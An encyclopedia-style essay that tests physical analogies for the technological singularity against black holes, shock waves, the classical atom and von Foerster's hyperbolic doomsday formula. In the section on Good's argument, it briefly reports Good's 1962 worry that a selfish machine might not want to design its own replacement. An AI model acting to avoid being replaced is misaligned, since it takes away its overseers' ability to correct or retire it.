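# Physical analogies for the technological singularity and how well they fit

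## What the technological singularity is and what physics lends it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in history after which present models would no longer describe events. Most writers link it to the creation of superintelligence, an intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. The name comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which an equation or theory stops giving a usable value. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to accelerating technology in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recorded in 1958. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied it to machine intelligence in 1983. Other physical analogies draw on the event horizon of a black hole, the chain reaction in uranium and the freezing of water.

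Whether these comparisons fit is a separate question from whether a technological singularity will ever happen. A reader can think the event likely and the comparison to black holes worthless, or the reverse.

People also mean different things by the term. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He uses the term in a sense between these two, for a process in which each generation of intelligent machines builds a more intelligent one, leading to superintelligence.

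That middle sense is about minds, whereas the definition at the top of this page is about history and people's models of it. Either could happen without the other. Economists might model a fast climb to superintelligence rather well, and some other technology might make history depart from every forecast without any superintelligence. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, would not have counted the second case, since for him superhuman intelligence is "the essence of the Singularity". The choice of definition affects which physics looks apt. Runaway processes such as chain reactions will appeal to someone who means a fast climb in intelligence, and black holes to someone who means a breakdown of models.

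### Good's argument

The reasoning behind the climb comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It is short enough to set out in full:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
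4. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops just before the proviso.)

There is a small gap between the third step and the fourth, because a machine that designs better than people may not be able to design one more intelligent than itself. Chalmers fills it by arguing that if people designed the first such machine, then designing it was within human ability. The machine is a better designer than people, so it can design something more intelligent than itself, and similar reasoning applies to its successor.

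The process in the fourth step is now called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the means by which it or its successors get better. The improvement is recursive when the system invents a better method of learning, because that changes the thing that does the improving. A chess program that grows stronger by playing against itself doesn't qualify, because its method of learning stays as its programmers left it. It also matters whether the system improves itself or designs a successor. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

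By his own account, Good's "explosion" contains very little physics. In the 1962 essay he predicted an "explosive development in science" and defined "explosive" in a note as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This is a claim about pace, which a reader can follow without knowing the physics of explosions.

It is also a stronger claim than the four steps justify. Suppose that each machine improves on the one before, but by only half as much as the previous time. The sequence never ends and every machine is better than the last, yet the total gain never reaches twice the size of the first step. Good recognized that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it probably did not. Chalmers restates the argument as three premises that an opponent can dispute separately. He proposes that there will be human-level AI within centuries, AI beyond the most intelligent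 human within decades of that, and, within further decades, AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He qualifies all three with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of inclination, or active prevention. The halving sequence is an objection to the last premise, which Good's reasoning is meant to support.

### The two parts of a black hole

General relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein published in 1915, predicts black holes. In this theory, mass bends space and time. If enough mass collapses into a small enough region, as the core of a very heavy star can when its fuel runs out, the bending becomes so strong that not even light can escape.

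The event horizon is the boundary of that region. From inside it, no signal or object can reach the outside. For a black hole that does not rotate, the radius of the horizon is

$$r = \frac{2GM}{c^2}$$

where $M$ is the mass, $G$ is Newton's gravitational constant and $c$ is the speed of light. Newton's physics happens to give the same formula by a shortcut. An object at distance $r$ from a mass $M$ can just escape if its speed $v$ satisfies $\frac{1}{2}v^2 = GM/r$; put the speed of light in place of $v$ and solve for $r$. (The shortcut is a memory aid, since Newton's theory does not treat light correctly.) For the Sun's mass the radius comes to about 3 km. The actual Sun has a radius of about 700,000 km, so it is nowhere near being a black hole. For the Earth's mass the figure is about 9 mm.

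The horizon is not a wall and need not contain any matter. Spacetime curvature is finite there, and general relativity works on both sides.

The gravitational singularity, inside the horizon, is where general relativity no longer works, often because the curvature it predicts grows without limit. In the simplest kind of black hole, anything that crosses the horizon reaches the singularity after a finite time by its own clock, and the theory cannot be extended past that moment. Many physicists take this as a sign that general relativity needs replacing under such conditions, and doubt that anything there is actually infinite.

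Much popular writing confuses the singularity with the event horizon, as in the remark that nobody can see past the singularity. The horizon is what blocks observation. An astronomer outside a black hole has a good theory of what happens just inside the horizon but will never receive an observation from there. At the singularity, the theory itself fails, and more ordinary observations would not fix it. A forecaster who compares the future to a black hole could therefore mean either that we have no data from there or that our models give no answer there, and these two claims require different evidence.

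### How to test an analogy

Philosophers have terms for the parts of a comparison like this. The positive analogy is the known likenesses between two things, and the negative analogy is the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of properties that the familiar thing has and the other may or may not share. Readers usually meet these terms through the philosopher Mary Hesse, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) credits them to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. In a 1966 book, Hesse contributed the idea of laying out an analogy as a table with one column for each thing. The rows show which properties match, and the columns show how the properties of each thing depend on each other.

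In the eighteenth century, for example, many physicists thought of heat as a fluid, and this analogy contributed a great deal to the theory of how heat travels through solids.

| Water in a pipe | Heat in a metal bar | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Flows from high pressure to low | Flows from high temperature to low | Positive |
| Flows faster when the pressure difference is larger | Flows faster when the temperature difference is larger | Positive |
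| Keeps the same total amount as it moves | Unknown at first; in fact, friction makes new heat | Neutral, later negative |

The difference in the last row refuted the idea that heat is a conserved fluid. In the 1840s James Joule warmed water by churning it with a paddle wheel, without any heat from a hot body. Hesse held that an analogy becomes unacceptable once an essential property of the familiar thing turns out to be missing from the other, and conservation is essential to how fluids flow. That seems too strict. An engineer can still calculate the heat lost through a wall with an equation of the same form as the one for a fluid, because no friction enters that problem, but would go badly wrong by treating heat as a conserved fluid inside a steam engine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that which differences are essential depends on the conclusion somebody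 wants to draw.

Hesse also asked that the matching properties be causally linked, in the familiar case, to the property being inferred in the new one. Without such a link, even a long list of likenesses may give the inference no support. For example, swans of the same color and line segments of the same length obey the same formal rules (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C), but this is no reason to infer that line segments share other properties of swans.

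The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) argued in *Structure-Mapping* that people understand an analogy by carrying over the relations between things, not the features of the things themselves. In the comparison of an atom to the solar system, for example, they carry over the idea that the lighter body revolves around the heavier one because of an attraction between them, but not the sun's yellow color.

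Some relations do not carry over either. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planets, but only the difference in mass has a counterpart in the atom. Gentner explains that mass belongs to a connected system with force, distance and motion, in which changing one changes the others, while temperature plays no part in that system. She calls the preference for connected systems systematicity. When two things share striking features but no such relations, as when a sunflower looks like the sun, she calls the match "mere appearance".

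Systematicity is a useful guide, but it can mislead. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is frozen, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does. Yet the warmer Mars was more likely to support life, because cold hinders life. The extra match therefore weakens the conclusion, even though it makes the analogy more complete. The strength of an analogy depends on how each relation affects the conclusion, rather than on how many relations match.

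Experimental evidence also suggests that people are easily drawn to analogies by surface resemblance. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports a study by Trench and Minervino in which people had to construct a persuasive analogy for a new situation. Each situation shared its underlying structure with a popular film that the participants had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Seventy percent of participants used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when it did not. A writer worried about the future will readily think of a black hole, which is dark, dangerous and impossible to come back from, but how easily it comes to mind doesn't show whether it shares any structure with the technological singularity.

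For the physical analogies in particular, four questions do most of the work:

1. What corresponds to what? A black hole has a mass, a horizon, a singularity, observers who stay outside and objects that fall in. A writer who says that humanity is approaching an event horizon should be able to say who stays outside.
2. What does the comparison imply about prediction? It might mean that forecasts fail completely, or only that forecasts of some kind fail beyond some date.
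3. What does it imply about irreversibility? Something can be hard to foresee and easy to undo, and the opposite also happens.
4. Where does the correspondence fail, and does the failure touch the conclusion? The missing yellow of the nucleus is harmless. The missing conservation of heat was not.

### Illustration or reason

An analogy can illustrate a claim that has other support, or it can serve as evidence for the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of analogies whose support ranges from almost conclusive to almost none. In a strong case, engineers can determine the stresses in a planned structure under twisting by building a system of pipes and measuring the water flowing through it, because the same equations govern both. In a weak case, the philosopher Thomas Reid judged it "not unreasonable" in 1785 to think other planets inhabited, because they orbit the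 sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does.

Benjamin Franklin's argument about lightning is a good model of how to offer an analogy as a reason. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its color, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracts the laboratory fluid, but nobody knew whether it also attracts lightning. Franklin identified this neutral analogy, thought the attraction probable, and asked for a test: "Let the experiment be made."

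One can tell which use a writer is making of the physics by removing it and checking whether the argument still holds. Chalmers's argument does, because its premises concern machines and their design. He says only that the process resembles a singularity in the strict sense closely enough for the name to be "not altogether inappropriate". Good's doubts about foresight also survive. He wrote in 1965 that later machines will all be the work of ultraintelligent designers, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" That is a reason for modesty about forecasts, good or bad, and it doesn't depend on gravity. But a writer who argues that nobody can forecast life after superintelligence because no light leaves a black hole has no argument without the physics.

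A comparison that begins as an aid to thought can shape the work of people who take it seriously. Some nineteenth-century physicists pictured atoms as tuning forks, each emitting light at its own set of frequencies, and spent years searching the spectra of the elements for the patterns of musical harmonics. Quantum theory later explained the spectra in a different way.

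## The singularity at the center of a black hole: a place where models fail

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology in an obituary, about ten years before "black hole" became a common term in physics. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958) is a memoir that Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society after his friend died in February 1957. In a paragraph on the future of abstract science, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that people might stop valuing it, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future." Ulam then mentions a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race," past which human life in its present form could not go on.

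This is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed, though later writers often treat it as his prediction. Ulam puts quotation marks around the remark about the human mind but not the one about the singularity. He doesn't date the conversation or say which of the two men brought up the word, and he doesn't mention intelligent machines. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) also show that when Ulam sent a first draft to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, he said he had written it "in haste" to meet a deadline and asked what to omit or add. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. The singularity sentence was in that draft, and Ulam printed it unchanged.

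### Essential singularities in mathematics

"Essential singularity" has an exact meaning in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. A complex number $z$ is a point on a plane, so it can approach zero from any direction. The functions $1/z$ and $e^{1/z}$ are both undefined at zero because they divide by $z$, but they behave very differently nearby. The table gives the size of each function when $z$ is 0.1 and then 0.01 from zero.

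| Direction of approach | Size of $1/z$ | Size of $e^{1/z}$ |
|---|---|---|
| From the right (positive numbers) | 10, then 100 | About 22,000, then about $3 \times 10^{43}$ |
| From the left (negative numbers) | 10, then 100 | About 0.00005, then about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ |
| From above (imaginary numbers) | 10, then 100 | 1, then 1 |

Whatever the direction, $1/z$ grows without limit. Mathematicians call this kind of singularity a pole, and it is fairly tame: multiply the function by $z$ and the trouble disappears. No such repair works for $e^{1/z}$. Written as a series, it is

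$$e^{1/z} = 1 + \frac{1}{z} + \frac{1}{2z^2} + \frac{1}{6z^3} + \cdots$$

The series never ends, so multiplying by any power of $z$ leaves infinitely many terms that still blow up. That makes the singularity essential. The function also takes every value except zero infinitely often, however close to the singularity one looks. To make it equal some number $w$, choose

$$z = \frac{1}{\ln w + 2\pi i k}$$

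for any whole number $k$ (other than $k = 0$ when $w$ is 1). Larger values of $k$ put $z$ closer to zero. The function equals 5, for instance, at a point about 0.15 from zero ($k = 1$) and again at a point about 0.0016 from zero ($k = 100$).

If von Neumann meant "essential singularity" in the mathematical sense, the term is closer to a claim about unpredictability. It suggests that the outcome could be almost anything and depends on tiny differences in how one arrives, whereas a pole suggests a quantity that grows forever.

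There is some reason to think he did mean it. Both men were mathematicians, and Ulam was writing for other mathematicians. On the next page of the memoir, Ulam recalls that von Neumann liked to comment on history "with a mathematician's formulation," and that his great knowledge of the past shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation." Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first known, and singularities obstruct it. Ulam took some care over this second image, which appears in his draft as "analytic prolongation."

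But the second half of his singularity sentence doesn't fit the technical meaning. The formula $e^{1/z}$ works at every point on the plane except zero, including those on the far side, so a function can continue past an essential singularity. The mathematical term for a line that no continuation can cross is "natural boundary." "Essential" can also simply mean "fundamental." Paraphrases often lose the speaker's exact words, so Ulam's sentence cannot settle whether von Neumann said "essential singularity," let alone whether he meant it technically.

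### Vinge's wording from 1983 to 1998

Vinge recalled in 2001 that he first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the passage he published in *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole." As evidence, he said that novelists like himself could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between so that the world would still make sense.

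The comparison mixes two parts of a black hole. The knotted space-time at the center is the singularity, but "impenetrable" suits the event horizon better. A reader of *Omni* could reasonably conclude that the future is hidden from us, that our theories fail there, or both.

By 1987 Vinge had replaced the image of the black hole. In his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, he describes trying to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. The web page *Vinge law* reproduces the passage that follows, whose central sentence is almost the same as the one in *Omni*. Vinge again writes that human history will reach "a kind of singularity," but he now describes it as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied."

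Vinge's famous 1993 essay doesn't mention black holes or event horizons either, although popular accounts have credited it with the event horizon comparison. He calls the singularity "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules." The best analogy he could find came from biology. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster. He expected machines to gain a similar lead over humans.

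Vinge also compared the singularity to a shock wave, an image from physics that deserves more attention than it gets. He had noticed that radical ideas, which took decades to spread when he began writing in the 1960s, now seemed to take about eighteen months. "Like the shock in a compressible flow," he wrote, the singularity moves closer as we speed up. Pressure changes travel through air at the speed of sound, so they run ahead of a slower aircraft and start to move the air aside before it arrives. When the aircraft flies faster than sound, they cannot outrun it, and a shock wave forms in front, where pressure and density jump almost at once. If the aircraft has a blunt nose, the shock stands well ahead of it just above the speed of sound and moves closer as the aircraft speeds up, which matches Vinge's description.

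A shock is also a good example of a model failing. Engineers often describe air with equations that leave out friction. In those equations the slope of the pressure becomes infinite at a shock. In real air it doesn't, because friction and the conduction of heat spread the jump over a very thin layer. Engineers can calculate what comes out the other side anyway, since mass, momentum and energy must balance across the jump. Air that meets a shock head-on at twice the speed of sound emerges with 4.5 times the pressure and about 2.7 times the density. So a smooth model can break down at a place and still leave people able to predict what lies beyond it, provided they know some quantities that carry across. Nobody has proposed anything comparable for a technological singularity, and without it the shock supports no forecast of what comes after. (Von Neumann knew this subject professionally. Ulam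 describes his wartime and later work on shocks, and his hope that computers would give a feeling for equations that defied other methods.)

In 1998, Vinge explained what he meant by "singularity" in a reply to commentators on his essay. He had taken the word from general relativity, and supposed that physicists had taken it from mathematics. He meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite, and said so when he agreed with the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, who had suggested that some "resistive term" would slow runaway growth. He told another commentator that the hint of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness, and he was willing to consider a different name.

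This comparison is much more modest than the one in *Omni*, because it still allows for a description, only a more complicated one. The 1987 sentence contains both the idea that new models must be applied and the idea that the world will pass "beyond our understanding." These are compatible only if somebody other than us applies the new models. Vinge did believe that superhuman minds might be unknowable, but he offered that as a conjecture with its own reasons, and physics gives it no support. When an old theory has failed at a singularity, human physicists have found the better one, often within a generation.

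### Whether the term comes from gravity

The computer scientist Amnon Eden takes the opposite view. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) holds that the term "appears to originate not from mathematical singularities" but from gravitational ones. This is right about *Omni* in 1983, and Vinge's own account agrees. But it can't be the full explanation, because Eden also traces the term to von Neumann, and "essential singularity" is a phrase from complex analysis. Eden also writes that von Neumann "forecasted" the singularity, where Ulam wrote of an "appearance of approaching" one. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry starts with the mathematical meaning, derives the black hole's singularity from it, and then turns to technology, which matches the order Vinge gave in 1998.

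The term may have two origins. Vinge remembered it occurring to him in 1982, and said he found Ulam's memoir when he looked for precursors for his 1993 essay. He didn't think the two ideas were quite the same, since von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind.

Eden spells out the analogy more fully than most writers. He writes that at the center of a black hole, quantities such as density and curvature "become infinite, or rather meaningless." He compares this to the measurement of intelligence, where an IQ score would be useless for describing a mind that far exceeds every human one.

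That is true, but for a rather ordinary reason. An IQ score measures how far a person is from the average of a human population, so it has no meaning for something outside that population's range. A kitchen thermometer similarly doesn't work in a blast furnace. When a scale fails, the thing being measured may or may not have done anything extraordinary, and somebody may be able to build a better instrument. Eden's "rather meaningless" therefore describes the situation better than his "infinite." He then explains the discontinuity by the event horizon, returning to the mixture in *Omni*.

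### Why relativists speak of incomplete paths

Physicists who work on general relativity also avoid defining a singularity as a point of infinite density, because that definition fails for the simplest black hole. Its spacetime is empty, so the density is zero at every point, and the singularity is not one of those points.

The problem is general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009, updated 2025) explains. Saying where something is requires a well-behaved geometry, and a singularity is a breakdown of the geometry. So the usual definition relies on paths, the possible histories of particles or observers, rather than locations. A path is incomplete if it stops after a finite time by the traveler's own clock and cannot be extended. A spacetime that contains such a path is singular.

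The definition needs a condition to exclude trivial examples. If you cut a hole in a sheet of paper, every line that used to pass through the hole now stops at its edge, but the lines would continue if you replaced the missing piece. Relativists therefore require that the spacetime already be as large as it can be. Another complication is that even flat, empty spacetime has paths of finite length for travelers whose acceleration grows without limit. The most widely used definition handles this with a more technical measure of length, and the Stanford entry reports that no strict definition has satisfied everyone.

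Infinite curvature, like infinite density, is a poor way to define a singularity, even though curvature does grow without limit near the center of a standard black hole. *Aspects of visible singularities in gravitational collapse* (2022) points out that curvature might grow without limit only along a path that takes forever to follow, so no traveler would reach infinite curvature. The effects of curvature also depend on how an observer moves. The stretching force it produces can tear one traveler apart while another, who speeds up and slows down in just the right way, approaches the same limiting point and feels nothing unusual. None of the kinds of irregular curvature that physicists can define is necessary or sufficient for an incomplete path.

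The definition also reflects what physicists have been able to prove. In 1965 Roger Penrose showed that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently extreme gravitational collapse leads to an incomplete path. He did not show that anything becomes infinite. The later theorems have the same limitation, and *The 1965 Penrose singularity theorem* (2014) remarks on how odd the situation is. If $\tau$ is the time on the traveler's clock and $\hat\tau$ the moment when the path ends, then the relevant measure of curvature can grow no faster than

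$$\frac{1}{(\tau - \hat\tau)^2}$$

but nobody knows in general whether it grows without limit at all. Roy Kerr, who found the equations for a rotating black hole in 1963, goes further. In a 2023 abstract that the blogger telescoper, in *Archive for singularity*, reproduces, he denies that there is any proof that black holes formed from real bodies contain singularities.

Incomplete paths suit Vinge's account better than infinite density does, because the theory provides no way to continue such a path. The simplest black hole also resembles his account in a way Vinge didn't mention. Once a traveler is inside, the singularity lies ahead in time, like a future date, so "center" is a slightly misleading word for it.

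Taken literally, however, general relativity implies that nothing comes after the end of the path, whereas Vinge expected a great deal to come afterwards. His comparison therefore depends on physicists' expectation that a better theory will fill in what general relativity leaves out. It likens forecasters who extend today's trends past the creation of superintelligence to physicists who apply general relativity all the way to the center of a black hole, so the civilization does not have to resemble the star in any way.

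### Hut's objection

In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017) argues that the comparison rests on a misunderstanding, and that predictions of a technological singularity are as wrong as predictions of singularities in physics have been. Physicists like to start with a model that is too simple and add detail where they need it. If the model predicts an infinity, it has left something out. When physicists talk about the "singularity" in a black hole, they mean an unknown core that only looks singular in a first approximation. People outside physics take the word to mean that infinities really exist, and make the same mistake about technology. They extend exponential growth beyond the range where it holds, even though Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was already leveling off.

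Hut's main example is the atom. Early in the twentieth century, physicists pictured it as a tiny solar system in which electrons circle a nucleus. But a charge that moves in a circle gives off radiation and so loses energy. According to the physics of the time, the distance $r$ of an electron from the nucleus of a hydrogen atom would shrink as

$$r^3 = r_0^3 - 4 r_e^2 c\,t$$

where $r_0$ is the starting distance, about $5.3 \times 10^{-11}$ meters, $r_e$ is a constant of about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ meters, $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is time. The distance reaches zero after about $1.6 \times 10^{-11}$ seconds. With both particles treated as points, the attraction between them then becomes infinite. Nobody concluded that atoms are singularities. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and over the following decades they replaced it with quantum theory.

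A rough version of the quantum calculation shows what the old model lacked. Confining an electron to a small region gives it energy of motion, and the smaller the region, the more it has. The total energy is approximately

$$E = \frac{\hbar^2}{2mr^2} - \frac{e^2}{4\pi\varepsilon_0 r}$$

where $m$ and $e$ are the electron's mass and charge and $\hbar$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants of nature. The second term is the attraction that drives the collapse. The first is new, and at small distances it grows faster, so the energy is lowest at a definite size. That size comes out as $5.3 \times 10^{-11}$ meters, which is about the actual size of a hydrogen atom.

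Hut's objection succeeds against anyone who expects intelligence or technology to become literally infinite. Many relativists would endorse the principle behind it. *Where Does General Relativity Break Down?* (Weatherall 2022) presents the common view that even if general relativity is approximately true, nobody should infer from it that truly singular behavior is possible. Hut makes a small mistake in applying the principle, since exponential growth is finite at every date and never leads to division by zero. Only steeper growth laws do that. His comments on Moore's law are a sensible warning about long extrapolations, and the warning doesn't depend on the word "singularity."

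He also states the principle too strongly. Whenever a prediction leads to division by zero, he writes, "we can be sure that new laws or regularities will set in." The history is more mixed:

| Where the equations fail | What repairs them | What happens to the object |
|---|---|---|
| The event horizon, in the most common textbook coordinates | A change of coordinates | Nothing special at that spot |
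| A shock wave, in the equations for air without friction | Friction and heat conduction, which physicists already understood | A sudden, finite jump |
| The classical atom | Quantum theory | Nothing; the atom is stable |
| The center of a black hole | Unknown; many physicists expect a quantum theory of gravity | A star has collapsed |

Only the atom is a clear case of new laws, since physicists disagree about the black hole. Crowther and De Haro (2021), in *Four Attitudes Towards Singularities*, sort the views in the literature into four groups. Two call for a theory that removes the singularities, and only one of those suggests that it must be a quantum theory of gravity. Crowther (2025), in *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?*, writes that this attitude is still dominant and traces it to the way quantum theory fixed problems in earlier classical theories. So confidence that black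 holes contain no real singularity rests partly on an analogy from electrons to gravity. This analogy is much better than most because it compares one physical theory with another, but nobody has yet been able to test whether a quantum theory would fix gravity in the same way.

Hut's objection is far less effective against the meaning that Vinge gave in 1998. Hut's statement that "new laws or regularities will set in" is close to what Vinge had been writing since the 1980s, that old models fail and new ones must replace them. Both men deny the infinity. Hut's examples do count against the *Omni* version, in which the world passes far beyond our understanding, because they are cases where understanding improved.

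The example of the atom is still something of a problem for Vinge. The old model of the atom failed completely, yet nothing happened to any atom. By contrast, a star that forms a black hole does collapse, whatever eventually replaces the singularity. So a model's failure alone doesn't show that the world is about to change dramatically. If a trend line reaches absurd values in some future year, an upheaval may be coming or the trend may level off, and we can't tell which from the physics. Vinge's argument depends on a reason separate from the black hole analogy, which is that minds greater than ours would be driving events.

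Another difference is how people discover that a model has failed. In both general relativity and the classical model of the atom, the calculation reaches a point where it cannot continue, so anyone who does the mathematics will notice. An economist who extends a growth trend past the arrival of superintelligence will usually get an ordinary number, with no sign that anything is wrong. Physics has failures like this too. Newton's theory gives Mercury a finite orbit, and astronomers learned only by observing the planet that the prediction was off by 43 arcseconds a century. Vinge suspects that forecasts may fail in this way, but physicists do not call the error in Mercury's orbit a singularity.

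## Growth that becomes infinite in finite time

An ordinary growth trend gives a finite value for every future date. Under a few growth laws, however, the value grows without limit as a particular date approaches and is undefined on that date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Unlike looser uses of "singularity", it specifies a date, so people can check the prediction.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

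Growth is exponential when a quantity $x$ grows in proportion to its own size:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = x_0 e^{kt}$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting value and $k$ is the growth rate. Money at a fixed rate of interest grows this way. At 2 percent a year it keeps doubling about every 35 years, but the balance is finite at every date.

Now suppose that the growth rate also rises with size. A larger population might invent more, for example, so that twice as many people grow at twice the percentage rate. The simplest law of this kind is

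$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx^2$$

The easiest way to solve it is to follow $1/x$ in place of $x$. Under this law $1/x$ falls by the same amount, $k$, every year:

$$\frac{1}{x} = \frac{1}{x_0} - kt$$

Because $1/x$ falls in a straight line, it reaches zero at $t = 1/(k x_0)$, and $x$ becomes infinite. This is called hyperbolic growth because the graph of $x$ is a hyperbola.

Take $k = 0.02$ and $x_0 = 1$, so that both quantities start out growing by 2 percent a year.

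| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 37.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 43.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | Infinite |

After ten years the two curves differ by only about 2 percent. The hyperbola doubles after 25 years, then after another 12.5, then another 6.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + ... adds up to 50, so infinitely many doublings fit before year 50. After year 50 the formula gives negative numbers, which are meaningless for a population or a computer's speed.

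If $dx/dt = kx^n$, growth becomes infinite in finite time for any $n$ greater than 1, not just $n = 2$. With the same starting values, this happens in year $50/(n-1)$, which is year 100 for $n = 1.5$, year 500 for $n = 1.1$, and year 5,000 for $n = 1.01$. A forecaster who estimates $n$ from rough data can therefore be wrong by centuries.

### The doomsday equation

The best-known forecast of this kind concerned people. In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a paper by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They called it "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026." Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as they multiply. People can communicate and form coalitions against nature, the authors reasoned, so a larger human population might grow faster. They collected 24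 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted this formula to them:

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. With an exponent so close to 1, this is almost exactly the hyperbola of the worked example. It typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent.

The date 2026.87 falls on 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years, so the exact day was a joke, as Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. It is harder to tell how much else was a joke. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would literally become infinite. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character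 in public. Von Foerster's papers show that he and his coauthors first planned to have humanity "choke" to death, and later changed this to "be squeezed."

According to the formula, the squeezing would have come very late. One day before doomsday, there would be about 62 trillion people, who would still have about two square meters of land each.

The date has now passed, and the world population is around 8.3 billion according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The next table compares the formula's mid-year values with United Nations estimates, in billions.

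| Year | Formula | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

For thirty years the formula was too low. Umpleby, who keeps a list of the follow-ups, includes one from 1975 with the title "Is Doomsday on Target?" and one from 1987 with the title "Still Ahead of Schedule." The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has the population still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. MacEachern, whom UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites, has it falling behind from about 1993. The formula and the record are within about 1 percent of each other in those years, so the answer depends on whose count one uses. (UA.News also describes the model as exponential. An exponential would have had no doomsday.)

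The growth rate went wrong much earlier. The formula's yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is 1.5 percent in 1960, 2 percent in 1977 and 4 percent in 2002. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the early 1960s and then declined, falling below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s. The formula's forecast of the total stayed good for nearly two more decades.

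It is fairly clear in hindsight that the forecast failed because the population boom was a one-time change. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the population grew because more children survived, thanks to sanitation, better food and the germ theory of disease. But death rates can fall only so far, and parents whose children survive tend to have fewer of them. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, said von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the economist Javier Birchenall accepts the mathematics but says the error lay in treating a temporary demographic change as a timeless law.

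Population growth is a poor example of a warning that helped to prevent the outcome it predicted. Growth peaked within a few years of the paper, and Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen even without the coercive policies that some governments later adopted. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that participants at the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* in Vienna, which discussed the value of such predictions, named the ozone layer as a case where alarm led to action.

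### How well the data fix a date

Yakovenko, a physicist, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted $1/N$ against time, as physicists often do when they suspect that a quantity will become infinite. Between about 1800 and 2000, the points lie close to a straight line that, when extended, reaches zero in 2030. So von Foerster's pattern was real, and his date was close to the one from modern data.

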